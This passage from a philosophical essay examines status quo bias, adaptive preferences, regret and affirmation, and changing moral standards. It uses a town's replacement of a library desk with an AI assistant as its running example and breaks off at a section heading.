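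Cohen tried to avoid the test by arguing that it concerns the value of consequences, while his principle concerns how we should treat valuable things. Nebel answers that acting rightly can itself make an outcome better. He imagines that he could save two drowning strangers by taking a lifebuoy from his mother, who would then drown. He finds it plausible that leaving her the lifebuoy produces the better outcome overall, even though more people die, because it is the right thing to do. If so, preserving something when we ought to can also improve the outcome, and the test applies to Cohen's principle. People who think that right acts are simply those with the best results will reject this argument, but they are unlikely to be value conservatives.

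### The Double Reversal Test

Bostrom and Ord also propose a longer test that deals with transition costs and risk differently. Suppose people have an average intelligence score of 100. A poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply and will lower the average by 10 points. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises it by 10 points. It seems clear that people should take the therapy and stay at 100.

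Many years later the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, the average will rise from 100 to 110. They could keep it at 100 by putting more poison in the water, but Bostrom and Ord think this would be absurd. So people should let the average rise. The original enhancement, in a world without poison, would also have raised it from 100 to 110. If the rise is good in the world with poison, there is a strong case that it is good in the world without it.

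In this story, "the status quo" could mean the present average, which is 100, or what will happen if nobody acts, which is a rise to 110. Someone who lets the average rise cannot be doing so because they prefer the present level.

According to Bostrom and Ord, her verdict already accounts for transition costs and risk, because schools would have to adapt to a score of 110 in either world. That makes the longer test harder for a value conservative, since the rise would disrupt existing ways of life in the poisoned world too. If she lets it happen there, she seems to accept that its benefits outweigh the disruption.

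One weakness is that staying at 100 requires poisoning people. Somebody might refuse to do that because it is terrible, even if they don't believe that 110 is better. A fairer version would use a therapy that wears off unless people renew it each year. They could then return to 100 without poison, simply by stopping, so choosing to renew would be clearer evidence that they preferred 110.

The library residents' refusal to give up the assistant does not support the same inference. By the time they vote, they already have the assistant and will keep it if the council does nothing, so they may be refusing because they are attached to what they have or to the default. Their vote therefore does not prove that the council was right to replace the desk.

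### Is the preference arbitrary?

Critics also call a preference for the status quo arbitrary. Nebel answers the subjectivists among them, who think the things we prefer give us no reasons to prefer them. On their view, a preference can be irrational only because of some other defect, such as ignorance.

People often favour the status quo even when they know just as much about the alternatives, so ignorance cannot explain every case. Nebel objects that a subjectivist who told us to ignore which option is the status quo would be assuming what is in dispute, that the status quo does not matter.

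The subjectivist could instead object that status quo bias depends on an artificial category. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who wants to avoid pain on every day except future Tuesdays, when he doesn't mind agony. If the artificial category in his preference makes him irrational, perhaps someone who favours whatever exists now is irrational too. Nebel replies that "now" is no more artificial a category than "me", and most of us think it rational to prefer an outcome because it is better for ourselves. A subjectivist who accepts the man's attitude to Tuesdays has no grounds to criticise status quo bias either.

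Nebel then describes a case he calls Traffic Genie, in which a genie offers the British Parliament a free switch to driving on the right. The road signs will change by magic, and drivers will wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right and make no extra mistakes. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to favour the left just because Britain already drives there.

A subjectivist might say that a preference for driving on the left seems arbitrary because the original choice was arbitrary, since the first lawmakers had no view about which side was better. Nebel thinks this explanation fails. If left-handed lawmakers had chosen the left out of superstition, they would have had a motive, but preferring the left today would be no more rational. He thinks the preference seems arbitrary because nobody has a reason to value left-hand traffic for its own sake. Subjectivists cannot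 give this explanation, because they do not believe there are reasons to value things for their own sake.

The argument succeeds against subjectivists, but it does not show that people should keep driving on the left or that a resident is right to defend the assistant. If the desk and the assistant are like the two sides of the road, and a free switch would bring a small improvement, she should switch. If switching would end something worth keeping, she has a reason to hesitate that Parliament lacks.

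### Dorsey's Independence principle

The philosopher Dale Dorsey is more worried about preferences that people form because they cannot get what they first wanted. Nebel recounts Dorsey's example of Erin, who tried for years to become a great dancer. After many rejections, she took up painting and trained herself to prefer it. Dorsey denies that her new preference makes a great painter's life better for her than a great dancer's. He relies on Independence, the principle that whether one option would be better for someone than another does not depend on which is more likely to happen.

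Nebel objects to Independence using the example of the metric system. The cost of switching gives the United States a reason to keep its customary units, but only because the country already uses them. Almost everyone accepts this reason, yet Independence would rule it out.

The counterexample depends on how we describe the options. "Using the metric system" could mean that a country has always used it, or that the country replaces its road signs and retrains its engineers to adopt it. If we compare complete histories, the second includes the cost of the new signs and is worse by that amount, however likely it is. Dorsey could therefore keep Independence by applying it only to complete histories.

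Nebel allows that a narrower principle might escape his objection, but he doubts that it would still rule out status quo bias. He seems to be right, because a conservative can include the destruction of the desk in the history, just as Dorsey would include the cost of the signs. Her preference for keeping the desk then doesn't depend on what is likely to happen. The narrower principle would still rule out a resident's ranking the same two histories differently only because one has become more probable. If she decides that the desk was never much use because she is certain it will never return, her mistake is violating Independence.

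Nebel's second objection does not involve costs. He asks whether he would be better off as a great basketball player than as a decent philosopher. To live the athlete's life, he would need more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy than he has. He sees no reason to ignore his actual attitudes when he compares the two lives. Many people would agree, but this defends only some of the preferences that depend on a person's current situation, and it does not show that Erin's is one of them.

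Nebel does not fully side with Erin either. Preferring painting may be good for her because she will be less frustrated, but that is a benefit of having the preference and does not make the painter's life better. If she learns that she could succeed as a dancer after all, her view of herself as a painter gives her some reason to carry on painting, though Nebel thinks this reason may be very weak.

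### One ranking for each starting point

Tversky and Kahneman's reference-dependent model describes someone who prefers x to y when she has x, and y to x when she has y:

x ≻ₓ y and y ≻ᵧ x.

The small letter shows where she starts. Her two preferences don't contradict each other, because she never holds both from the same starting point. The same was true of the resident who switched from the desk to the assistant.

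The philosopher Frederic Schick describes the same behaviour with a ranking that doesn't change. His *Status Quo Basing and the Logic of Value* (1999) addresses the charge that people are illogical when they value situations by what they would gain or lose. As Nebel explains it, Schick's approach is to describe the options in more detail. "Having the desk" then becomes two options, keeping a desk we have and getting a desk we don't have, and "having the assistant" divides in the same way. One ranking can put keeping the desk above getting the assistant, and keeping the assistant above getting the desk. People who choose this way haven't reversed a preference, because the two comparisons involve four different options.

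This may make consistency too easy to achieve. A shopper who buys meat labelled "90% lean" but rejects the same meat labelled "10% fat" could also claim that the options are different. Nebel objects that Schick's approach permits almost every effect of wording, and argues that we need some account of value to decide which differences matter. A value conservative would say that keeping something really is different from getting it when the thing is worth preserving, but we cannot determine whether she is right just by describing the options more finely.

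The economist Michael Mandler offers another account, which Nebel also mentions. Someone may be unable to rank the desk against the assistant and yet not be indifferent between them. If she switches only to something she ranks at least as high as what she has, she will stay with whichever one she has. Mandler defends this rule by its good effects, since it can keep her from missing better outcomes that she foresees, and he makes no claim about the worth of the desk itself.

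Nebel also cautiously suggests why the status quo might deserve a special place in comparisons. Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" may not be transitive, so that A could be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. He starts with a long life that contains two years of terrible torture. Four years of slightly milder torture seem worse, eight years of still milder torture seem even worse, and so on, until the life contains one extra mosquito bite a month. Yet the life with the extra bites seems better than the one with two years of torture. If Temkin is right, there may be no best option, because each could be worse than some other. We could still compare each option with what we have now and choose the one that improves on it most. This defence depends on Temkin's examples, however, and Nebel is not sure that we should give up transitivity.

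### What the starting point costs

This example uses the earlier values of 100 for the desk and 110 for the assistant, with a premium of 20 for whichever service exists. In this example, a town could also have a combined service, worth 125, in which librarians check the assistant's answers to harder questions.

| The town has | Value with premium | Value of the alternatives | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
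| Desk | 120 | Assistant 110, combined 125 | Refuse the assistant, accept the combined service |
| Assistant | 130 | Desk 100, combined 125 | Keep the assistant |
| Combined service | 145 | Desk 100, assistant 110 | Keep the combined service |

A town that starts with the desk can end up with a service worth 125, while a town that starts with the assistant, which is better than the desk, stays at 110. Economists call it path dependence when an outcome depends on where people started or on the order in which they received their options.

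The order in which towns hear about their options can affect what they end up with, even if they start in the same place. Suppose that two towns have desks worth 100 and could adopt a service worth 125 or one worth 140. The first town hears about the 125 service first and accepts it, since 125 is more than the 120 its desks are worth with the premium. It then refuses the 140 service, because the service it already has is now worth 145 with the premium. The second town hears about the 140 service first and adopts it.

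A preference for the status quo can block small improvements but allow a large one. If suppliers offered a town with the desk three upgrades worth 10 each, one at a time, the town would refuse them all. If they offered all three at once, the town would compare 130 with 120 and accept.

Even so, the town can never go round in circles. It moves from one service to another only if

value of the new service > value of the old service + 20.

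Every move therefore raises the value, before any premium, by more than 20, so the town could not return to where it began without lowering that value. This protects the town from what philosophers call a money pump, a series of exchanges in which a person pays a little each time and ends up with what she had at the start, but poorer.

It is harder to say whether the town with the assistant has lost anything. If the premium reflects real value, the town is right to keep 130 and refuse 125, but if the premium is a bias, the town gives up 15. It can never give up more than 20 if it considers every available service, because it would accept any service that was better by more than 20.

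### Von Weizsäcker's result

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, asks whether we can still judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences if it also shapes those preferences. He compares this to measuring a table with a rod that changes length to suit the table. He thinks we can still judge the economy this way if we know how it changes people's preferences.

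His answer depends on a special sense of "adaptive". Preferences are adaptive in this sense if anyone who is used to x but prefers y would still prefer y to x after getting used to y. For instance, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris after settling there. People whose preferences never change also meet this condition. It does not require anyone to have lowered their hopes, as the people in Sen's examples have.

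Von Weizsäcker calls a series of changes an improvement sequence if a person welcomes each one at the time. He shows that, under certain conditions, such a sequence never leads a person with adaptive preferences back to where she began.

He gives a short proof for cases in which we can measure how much people value things. Let U(y; x) be the value of y to someone who is used to x, and assume that people value each thing most when they are used to it. If she welcomes a move from x to y, then

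U(x; x) < U(y; x) ≤ U(y; y).

So after each welcome move, once she is used to her new situation, she values it more than she valued the previous one. Such moves cannot take her back to x, because the value of x to someone used to x would then have to be higher than itself. The library premium has this form. When the town moves from the desk to the combined service, the three numbers are 120, 125 and 145.

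Without measurable values, adaptive preferences are not enough. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with three options.

| Used to | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Someone used to A prefers B to A, and still does once she is used to B. The same is true of the moves from B to C and from C to A, so her preferences are adaptive but go round in a circle. The general proof therefore assumes that preferences change smoothly, that people prefer more of everything to less, and that a person's preferences at different times fit together in a regular way.

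He also proves a result in the other direction. If no improvement sequence is circular, and what people eventually buy at given prices and incomes does not depend on their original tastes, then preferences must be adaptive. There is then also a fixed ranking in which y stands above x exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014), a later article, presents the two results together.

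The library example has no circles, but it fails the second condition because one town settles at 110 and the other at 125. No improvement sequence connects the desk with the assistant in either direction, so this method cannot rank them. Von Weizsäcker recognises this general difficulty and thinks that when the final choice depends on the original preferences, people are likely to reach an option that is better than its neighbours but not the best available.

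He also argues that markets let entrepreneurs introduce products that most people would reject beforehand and approve of afterwards. But later approval is weak evidence of progress, because the library premium would lead residents to approve even of an assistant worth only 90, less than the desk.

In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a reply to the theory, Christoph Vanberg also questions von Weizsäcker's assumption that people would rather go through a series of improvements than stay where they are, even though they know their tastes will change on the way. This is plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but less so for alcohol or tobacco, because a person may want each further drink and still wish, at the start, not to become a drinker.

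Vanberg also worries about coercion. Suppose someone would refuse to move directly from x to z but would willingly move from x to y and then from y to z. If an economist concludes that z is truly better for her, a government might force her to move there directly, as a parent might force a child to practise the piano. But an account of which state is better does not determine who may decide to move there, and forcing her would conflict with von Weizsäcker's own aim of respecting people's choices.

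### Approving both the change and its undoing

Status quo bias can make the same person refuse a change and then, once it has happened, refuse to undo it. The economist Tibor Scitovsky discovered that a standard test in welfare economics can have the opposite result, with both the change and its reversal passing. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in a way that leaves someone better off than before and no one worse off, even if the winners never actually pay.

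Suppose that a library gives two residents, Ana and Ben, a few hours of help each week.

| | Ana receives | Ben receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old plan | 2 hours with a librarian | 1 hour with the assistant |
| New plan | 1 hour with a librarian | 2 hours with the assistant |

Each of them prefers one hour of each kind of help to two hours of the same kind, and two hours of the usual kind to one hour of it. These preferences never change.

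If the library adopts the new plan, Ben gains and Ana loses. But Ben could give Ana one of his two hours with the assistant. She would then have one hour of each kind, which she prefers to her old two hours with a librarian. Ben would be no worse off than before, so the new plan passes.

Suppose the library considers going back. Ana would gain and Ben would lose. She could give him one of her two hours with a librarian, leaving him with one hour of each kind. He prefers that to two hours with the assistant, and she would be no worse off than under the new plan, so undoing the change also passes the test.

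This is the Scitovsky reversal, which happens because the two plans provide different goods and distribute them differently, and the test is based on how people could share the goods, whether or not they do. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and undoing it fails. Under this rule the library could not approve either move, so it would stay with whichever plan it had. A rule meant to prevent contradictory advice can therefore favour the status quo, even though neither Ana nor Ben is biased towards it.

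### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Economists often measure gains and losses in money, and they need a baseline to do it. A resident's willingness to pay for the desk is the most she would give up to get it, starting without it. Her willingness to accept is the least she would take to give it up, starting with it. If m is her income and W(state, money) is her welfare, the two amounts satisfy

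W(desk, m − willingness to pay) = W(no desk, m)

W(no desk, m + willingness to accept) = W(desk, m).

The most a resident would pay for the desk and the least she would accept to give it up can differ without any bias. If she has £20 to spare, she cannot pay more than £20 for the desk, but she can refuse £50 to give it up. The two amounts may also differ because people feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

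Suppose a resident would want at least £60 a year to give up the desk but would pay at most £30 a year to get it back. Closing it would save £45 a year for each resident, and reopening it would cost the same. Before the closure, the saving is too small to compensate her, so a council that relies on her figures should keep the desk. Afterwards, reopening it would cost more than she would pay, so the council should leave it closed.

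She has preferred the desk throughout and may never have liked the assistant. The council's advice has changed because it started from the desk the first time and from the assistant the second. The council could avoid the change by using the same measure both times, but it would have to decide which one, because the desk is worth having at £60 but not at £30.

Reck and Seibold, in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, find that the welfare effects of such preferences depend on whether they reflect a bias or something people have good reason to care about. If the resident's extra £30 comes from a bias, the council should not let it decide the matter. If losing the desk is worse for her than never having had it, the council has a reason to count the £30 before the closure and cannot assume that her lower figure afterwards measures what she lost.

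## Judging a change by the people, attachments and standards it produced

If losing the desk is worse for a resident than never having had it, that is probably because of what she came to care about while she had it. A change also gives people new things to care about, so someone may later be glad of a decision she was right to oppose. Philosophers disagree about whether her gladness counts in the decision's favour. The clearest cases are decisions that brought a person into existence.

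### A child who would not have existed

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a fourteen-year-old girl who chooses to have a child, though she is too young to give it a good start in life. If she waited several years, she would have a different child, whom she could look after better. Her family advise her to wait, and their advice seems right.

Yet her son cannot complain that she should have waited to give him a better start, because if she had waited, he would not have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It complicates the usual comparison with what would have happened otherwise, because he would then have had no life to compare with the one he has.

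Parfit also remarked that the mother could reasonably not regret having conceived, even though things would have been better if she had waited. The same is true of a grandmother who begged her to wait, but now loves the boy and would not exchange him for a grandchild with an easier childhood. The grandmother need not take back her advice, because she gave it before the boy existed and she came to love him.

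Five years earlier, in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil* (1979), the philosopher Robert Adams had made a similar point about whole lives. Most of us owe our existence to a long chain of events, some of them terrible, that brought our ancestors together. It is hard to be wholeheartedly glad to exist and also wish that none of those events had happened. Adams judged that it would be unreasonable for the writer Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, to wish that she had never been deaf or blind. Nebel does not share that judgement, but he is inclined to accept Adams's weaker claim that we may reasonably be glad of our actual partners, children and lives, even if others would have made things go better. On the weaker claim, the young mother can reasonably be glad of her child, and Keller can still reasonably wish that she could see.

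### From "I will be glad" to "I should"

If the mother's gladness is reasonable, and she could have predicted it, why couldn't she have used it as a reason to conceive? Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines this inference. By being glad of a choice she means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, which a person can do without feeling happy. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

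1. If I make this choice, I will later be glad that I made it.
2. My gladness will be reasonable and will not come from misleading evidence.
3. If I can foresee that I will reasonably prefer something, and I will be in no worse a position to judge it then than I am now, I should prefer it now.
4. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
5. So I should make it.

People reason like this all the time, often correctly. Harman once had to choose between working on her paper and going to a film. She realised she would be glad to have worked, and rightly chose to work. The second premise excludes some cases where this reasoning obviously fails, such as when a drug would make someone delighted with choices that were ruining her life, or when an explorer foresees that misleading evidence will convince him his expedition was worthwhile.

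In a more difficult case, a couple must decide whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear well enough to grow up among hearing people. They know that without it he will probably become a happy deaf adult, and that his deafness will have helped to form his friendships and interests. They will love him as he is and will not wish that he had turned out utterly different. So they can predict that if they refuse the implant, they will later be glad they did, and their gladness will not be confused or misinformed.

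Harman thinks the baby's parents should still choose the implant, and she rejects the third premise, which she calls Reflection for Desires. It is appealing because it resembles a principle about beliefs. If I know that better evidence will convince me tomorrow that a bridge is unsafe, I should believe it today. Beliefs are always supposed to be true, and the truth about the bridge is the same on both days. But what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love, which does change. The parents do not yet love the deaf adult their baby may become, so it is not yet reasonable for them to have the preference that loving him would later justify.

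One could object that the parents' later preference is unreasonable because love has warped their judgement. Harman replies that they can judge perfectly well. They can admit that the implant would have made things better for everyone, including their son, and still prefer the son they know. The young mother is a less decisive example, because waiting would not have been better for the child she actually has. Harman's boldest conclusion, that we can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way we should care about, therefore depends on the example of the deaf child and on her assumption that deafness is considerably worse than hearing. Many deaf people reject that assumption. Refuting the third premise requires only the weaker claim that the parents are not obliged to prefer leaving their baby deaf.

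A quicker objection seems to be that the reasoning supports both conceiving now and waiting, because if the fourteen-year-old waits and has a son called Tommy in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. Harman agrees that this shows the reasoning is faulty but denies that it explains why. When people expect to be glad either way, they tend to conclude that both choices are reasonable, and a fourteen-year-old can see that conceiving now is not. Nor should she pick whichever choice would make her gladder. Mary, another of Harman's characters, has four children and can barely keep the household going. She should stop at four, even though she would then feel only mild satisfaction at having been prudent, whereas if she had a fifth, she would find the thought of life without that child unbearable.

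Expecting to be glad about a choice is still a reason to think it is right, though other facts can defeat that reason. Harman lists four such facts: the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love or attachment, or come from the person's inability to identify with who she would otherwise have been.

Before the library vote, the council might have told residents that they would be glad of the assistant within a year. That would have been a fair argument for the resident who wants answers at midnight, because she would be glad of a benefit she already wanted. But it would have been a poor one for the night-shift workers, who are glad because of friendships they formed through the assistant after the vote.

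The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that Harman had refuted the third premise only for preferences that come from love. She answered that once the general principle has failed, we have no reason to trust a restricted version of it. Her answer may be too quick for judging technologies, since most of what people like about a library assistant has little to do with anyone they love. Her examples leave it unclear whether growing fond of a tool, or getting used to it, should discredit a prediction that we will be glad of it, as love does.

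### Regret and affirmation

R. Jay Wallace also separates gladness from justification, but he is more troubled by what gladness commits us to. *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace, 2016), a summary of his book, describes all-in regret as a preference that something in the past had gone otherwise. It resembles an intention because it commits the person to changing the past if she could. Affirmation is the opposite preference, and nobody can hold both towards the same event at the same time.

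Wallace argues that affirming something commits a person to affirming the earlier events it depended on, which he calls the affirmation dynamic. The young mother affirms her child's existence, and the child would not have existed if she had not decided to conceive, so she is committed to affirming that decision. This explains why she cannot regret the decision, but it does not make the decision right.

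Wallace uses the same distinction against Bernard Williams's discussion of a painter, modelled on Gauguin, who deserts his family, sails to Tahiti and becomes a great artist. In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, Wallace (2016) reads Williams as arguing that the successful painter cannot regret leaving, because his whole life now rests on his art, and that his success therefore justifies his having left. Wallace agrees that the painter cannot regret leaving but denies that his success justifies it. Carla Bagnoli reads Williams as arguing in the reverse order, that the painter need not regret leaving because his artistic ambitions already gave him good reasons to go. Wallace asks what those reasons could have been, given that nobody knew at the time whether the painter would succeed.

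The dynamic also applies to things a person did not decide. Someone whose life revolves around expensive pursuits, such as opera or academic philosophy, may be committed to affirming the unjust social conditions that made those pursuits possible, which Wallace calls the bourgeois predicament. Our love for particular people may even commit us to affirming past atrocities without which they would never have been born. Wallace accepts this conclusion and describes it as a modest form of nihilism.

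One way to resist it is to affirm things only conditionally. We can be glad that firefighters rescued a family without being glad there was a fire, and someone can be glad she took her umbrella, given that it rained, without having any view about whether it should have rained. Wallace concedes that a person could take this attitude towards everything, including the people she loves, but he doesn't think parents see their children that way.

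The conditional attitude seems natural for the Sunday group. A member can be glad that the group formed, given that the council had installed the assistant, and still think that the council should have kept the desk. He can also wish that he had met the same people at the desk, much as Wallace allows that the young mother can wish she had had the same child later. Councillors who hear him praise the group should not assume that he now supports their plan.

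Na'aman (2017), in *Can We Intend the Past?*, rejects the basis of the dynamic. We intend ends and the means to them because we can still act. We can't change the past, so Na'aman thinks it is confused to hold an attitude towards it that resembles an intention, as if looking back were choosing between two courses of history. If he is right, the mother's love doesn't commit her to any attitude towards her decision to conceive. This would remove Wallace's horrifying conclusions, but also his explanation of why she cannot regret what she did. The claim that her gladness doesn't justify her decision would still stand, because it never depended on the dynamic.

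### Preferring a life one knows

People can prefer what happened even when nobody owes their existence to it. In *Personal Value, Biographical Identity, and Retrospective Attitudes*, Golub says he believes his life would have gone better if his parents had moved from Romania to France when he was a child. He still prefers the life he had, for his own sake rather than out of duty to anyone else. Golub thinks this preference is rationally permissible, though a sceptic would call it ordinary status quo bias. He explains it by his attachments to particular people and projects and by a commitment to his own life story.

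Golub also has to explain why such preferences usually strengthen with time. A job interview that someone botched this morning seems worth regretting, while a better school she missed at seven may not, since so much of what she now values came afterwards. But Golub does not say that people are mistaken if their regret lasts or even grows. In most cases, he thinks neither regret nor affirmation is required. That gives the council little guidance, because two residents with the same history could look back on the assistant differently and both be reasonable.

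Kieran Setiya explains the preference by what a person knows. In *Retrospection*, Setiya (2016) argues for a principle of specificity, under which it can be rational to respond more strongly to the facts that give us reasons than to the mere fact that such reasons exist. I may know that in another town some friend would have made my life better, but I know my actual friend's jokes, her kindness when my father died and the way she argues about films. In his later book *Midlife*, quoted in a Times Higher Education review, Setiya applies the idea to his own regret at not having become a doctor. He may think that he would have been better off, but he does not know what he calls "the enveloping substance of the work".

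At the public meeting, a resident could have predicted that the assistant would help somebody in some new way, but not the Sunday group, its members or their arguments over who brings the biscuits. A year later she knows these details, and she doesn't know what the desk would have produced in the same year. Knowing such details could make her stronger feeling for the assistant reasonable, but it doesn't show that the assistant did more good, because she would have had different details to be fond of if the desk had stayed.

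Golub doubts that knowledge is the explanation. He believes that even if he learned every fact about the life he would have had in France, it would still be reasonable for him not to regret missing it. Nobody can test that case, but his intuition points to a practical difference. If specificity explains residents' preference for the assistant, a vivid account of what the desk would have done should weaken that preference, whereas a preference based on attachment should survive.

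### When the change alters the person who judges it

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) deals with choices that change the chooser. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned any other way, as seeing colour for the first time does, and also changes their deepest preferences. Her examples include having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire.

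In Paul's vampire story, all your friends have already become vampires. They love it and say no human could understand what it is like. Under ordinary decision theory, you should choose the option with the highest expected value. But you cannot work out what being a vampire would be worth to you, because you don't know what it is like and becoming one would give you tastes you don't have now. Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the matter, since they formed it as vampires. Paul suggests that you can still choose rationally by asking whether you want to find out what such a life is like and who you would become.

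Very few people who use a library assistant will be transformed in her sense. A trial week would tell most of them what it is like. But her question about whose preferences should count still applies to the man who used to enjoy talking his questions through and now prefers typing them.

Richard Pettigrew proposes an answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats the decision rather like one made for a group, made up of the person's past, present and future selves. Each self assigns a value to each possible outcome, and the person gives each self a weight and chooses the option with the highest weighted total. Pettigrew does not think one set of weights is right for everybody.

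Suppose the man gives his past self a weight of 0.2 and his present and future selves 0.4 each. The scores below are out of 10, and the future self in each row is the one he would become under that option.

| Decision | Past self | Present self | Future self | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before: keep the desk | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Before: install the assistant | 4 | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
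| A year later: keep the assistant | 4 | 9 | 9 | 8.0 |
| A year later: restore the desk | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6.8 |

He should oppose the change and then oppose undoing it, even though his weights have stayed the same. The original plan would win only if he gave his future self a weight above 0.8. Restoration would win a year later only if he gave his past self a weight above about 0.38, assuming he divided the rest equally between his other two selves.

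The arithmetic assumes that a 9 from the later self means as much as a 9 from the earlier one, which may not be true if his rating standard has changed. Giving future selves a lot of weight is also dangerous, because a council could then justify nearly any service that reliably made people like it. The same objection applies to AI systems that alter their users' preferences. A person can guard against this by giving more weight to the self who has to decide, but he will then miss some changes that he would have come to love.

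### Adaptation and resignation

Weighting also leads to a troubling result when the future self is content because she has stopped hoping for anything better. Amartya Sen's hopeless beggar and dominated housewife are examples, and both could score well on a survey that counted only satisfied desires.

Martha Nussbaum shares Sen's worry but thinks people are sometimes right to adapt their desires to their circumstances. A short child who dreams of being the world's best basketball player, or a bad singer who hopes to be the best in opera, may do well to want something else. She judges other cases by a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, which she thinks everyone should have the chance to exercise. If a woman says she doesn't mind lacking one of them, Nussbaum does not take her contentment as proof that she has what she is owed.

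Elizabeth Barnes objects to applying this reasoning to disability. Many disabled people say they are glad to be as they are, and others dismiss this as merely the result of having adjusted to disability. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Barnes argues that people adjust to good states as well as bad ones, so adjusting to a state does not show that it is bad. A critic who relies on the adjustment has therefore assumed that disability is bad, which is what she needed to prove. Harman takes a middle position. She thinks a deaf adult's preference for her own life is not at all misguided, but that we cannot infer from it that being deaf is as good as hearing.

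People's adjustment to a change doesn't settle the matter, so we need another way to tell healthy adaptation from resignation. Nebel looks at what the person has come to prefer. On this view, domination has features that give anyone reason to avoid it, so a preference for being dominated is irrational, however it arose, and is no evidence of what is good for the person who has it. This handles Sen's examples well, but it helps less with deafness, where people disagree about which features are bad and Barnes would question who gets to decide that.

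Another test is to ask what the person would do if the better option came back. A Polish speaker whom the library assistant regularly sends to the wrong office may still rate it 8 out of 10, because she has learned to expect little from official services. If the council corrected the fault and she started using it twice as often, her 8 would have reflected resignation. If the man who now types his questions were offered a librarian at no cost, tried a few conversations and went back to typing, his preference would have passed the test.

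The test can fail in both directions. Someone who has given up completely may refuse the better option when it arrives, and a deaf adult who hasn't given up on anything may decline a treatment because her friendships and language are now bound up with her deafness. It helps to ask people who refuse what they would lose. If they can describe things worth having, they are probably refusing out of attachment. If they can say only that complaining never got them anywhere, the council has found a problem to fix. Patients' ratings of their own health are hard to interpret for a similar reason.

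### When moral standards change

A change can also alter the moral standards by which people judge it. Philosophers of technology call this technomoral change. Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink explored it in *Exploring Techno-Moral Change* (2009) through a scenario about an anti-obesity pill. They wanted ethicists to stop judging future technologies as if morality would not change.

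People might first judge such a pill by their present ideas about willpower and health, but the pill could then change those ideas. If it were cheap and safe, people might stop treating excess weight as a failure of self-control and start blaming those who refused to take the pill, and insurers might agree. Someone who opposes the pill today because it rewards a lack of discipline could find in twenty years that few people understand the objection. We can use a scenario like this to see that a standard could change, but not to estimate how likely the change is.

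Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek looked for moral change in what people were already saying. *Ethics from Within* (2019) starts from a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, we can easily alter it but don't know its effects, and by the time we know them, it is hard to alter. In the moral version Kudina and Verbeek add, we don't know before a technology arrives how it will affect our values, and afterwards we judge it by values it has helped to change.

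Kudina and Verbeek studied how people used the idea of privacy in online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small display. The device made people ask what it means to be private in a café where anyone's glasses might be recording. Kudina and Verbeek conclude that ethicists can follow a value while it is still changing. The discussions are better evidence of how people start to rethink privacy than of where they end up, because Google stopped selling the consumer version in 2015, before most people had worn the glasses or sat opposite someone wearing them.

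The relativist worry is that nobody can say whether the later standard is better. The assistant may be an intrusion by the standard of the public meeting and perfectly decent by the standard of a year later. If every standard comes out best when judged on its own terms, a review will favour the change if it is held afterwards but not if it is held before.

One reply is that one period can be right even when another disagrees with it. People in one century accepted slavery and people in a later one condemned it, but hardly anyone thinks the two views are equally good. This refutes the most general form of relativism, but the council still can't tell from it which of its own two standards to trust.

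A more practical reply is to check whether the new standard addresses the concerns behind the old one. Before the vote, residents thought that a library should never keep a record of who asked what, because a person might be asking about an illness or a divorce. After a year, most of them don't mind that the assistant stores their questions. If they have learned that it deletes every question within a day and that no one else can read them, there is good reason to think the new standard is better, since someone who still held the old one could see why others had relaxed it. If they have only stopped thinking about it, their original worry is still just as valid.

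This check has a bias of its own, because it judges the new standard by old concerns. People sometimes discover that an old concern was a mistake, as many did when they stopped thinking it improper for women to cycle. In such cases, one should be able to explain what was wrong with the concern without mentioning that the technology is now familiar. The argument that women were always entitled to travel alone passes this test, because someone could have made it, and lost, before the bicycle existed, whereas "everyone does it now" appeals only to familiarity.

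### When later approval supports the first decision

Harman's account of gladness that comes from love justifies only the later attitude, as do the accounts of Wallace, Golub and Setiya. The young mother, the man who never moved to France and the members of the Sunday group can all be glad of what happened without anyone having been wrong to oppose it. Healthy adaptation also justifies only the later attitude, since a person who makes a good life in a new situation has not shown that somebody was right to put her there. Nor does approval after a transformative experience justify the earlier choice, although Paul would allow that wanting to find out what the experience is like can justify choosing it beforehand.

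Pettigrew's weighting can also justify the earlier decision if the person's weights favoured it at the time. The earlier decision can be justified in Harman's ordinary cases too, where people are glad because of a benefit they already had reason to want. A new moral standard can support the earlier decision if it corrects an error that people could have recognised at the time. If the correction depends on something nobody could have known, such as how the assistant would handle private questions, the council's choice went well, but whether it was entitled to take the risk is a separate question.

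## Experiments on the status quo and judgements of technology

A resident may prefer the assistant once she has it because she has come to love, know or depend on something it brought. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people also favour what they have before any of this has had time to happen. In their experiments, the status quo was set up only minutes earlier or is just described in a sentence on a questionnaire.

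### Choosing with and without a label

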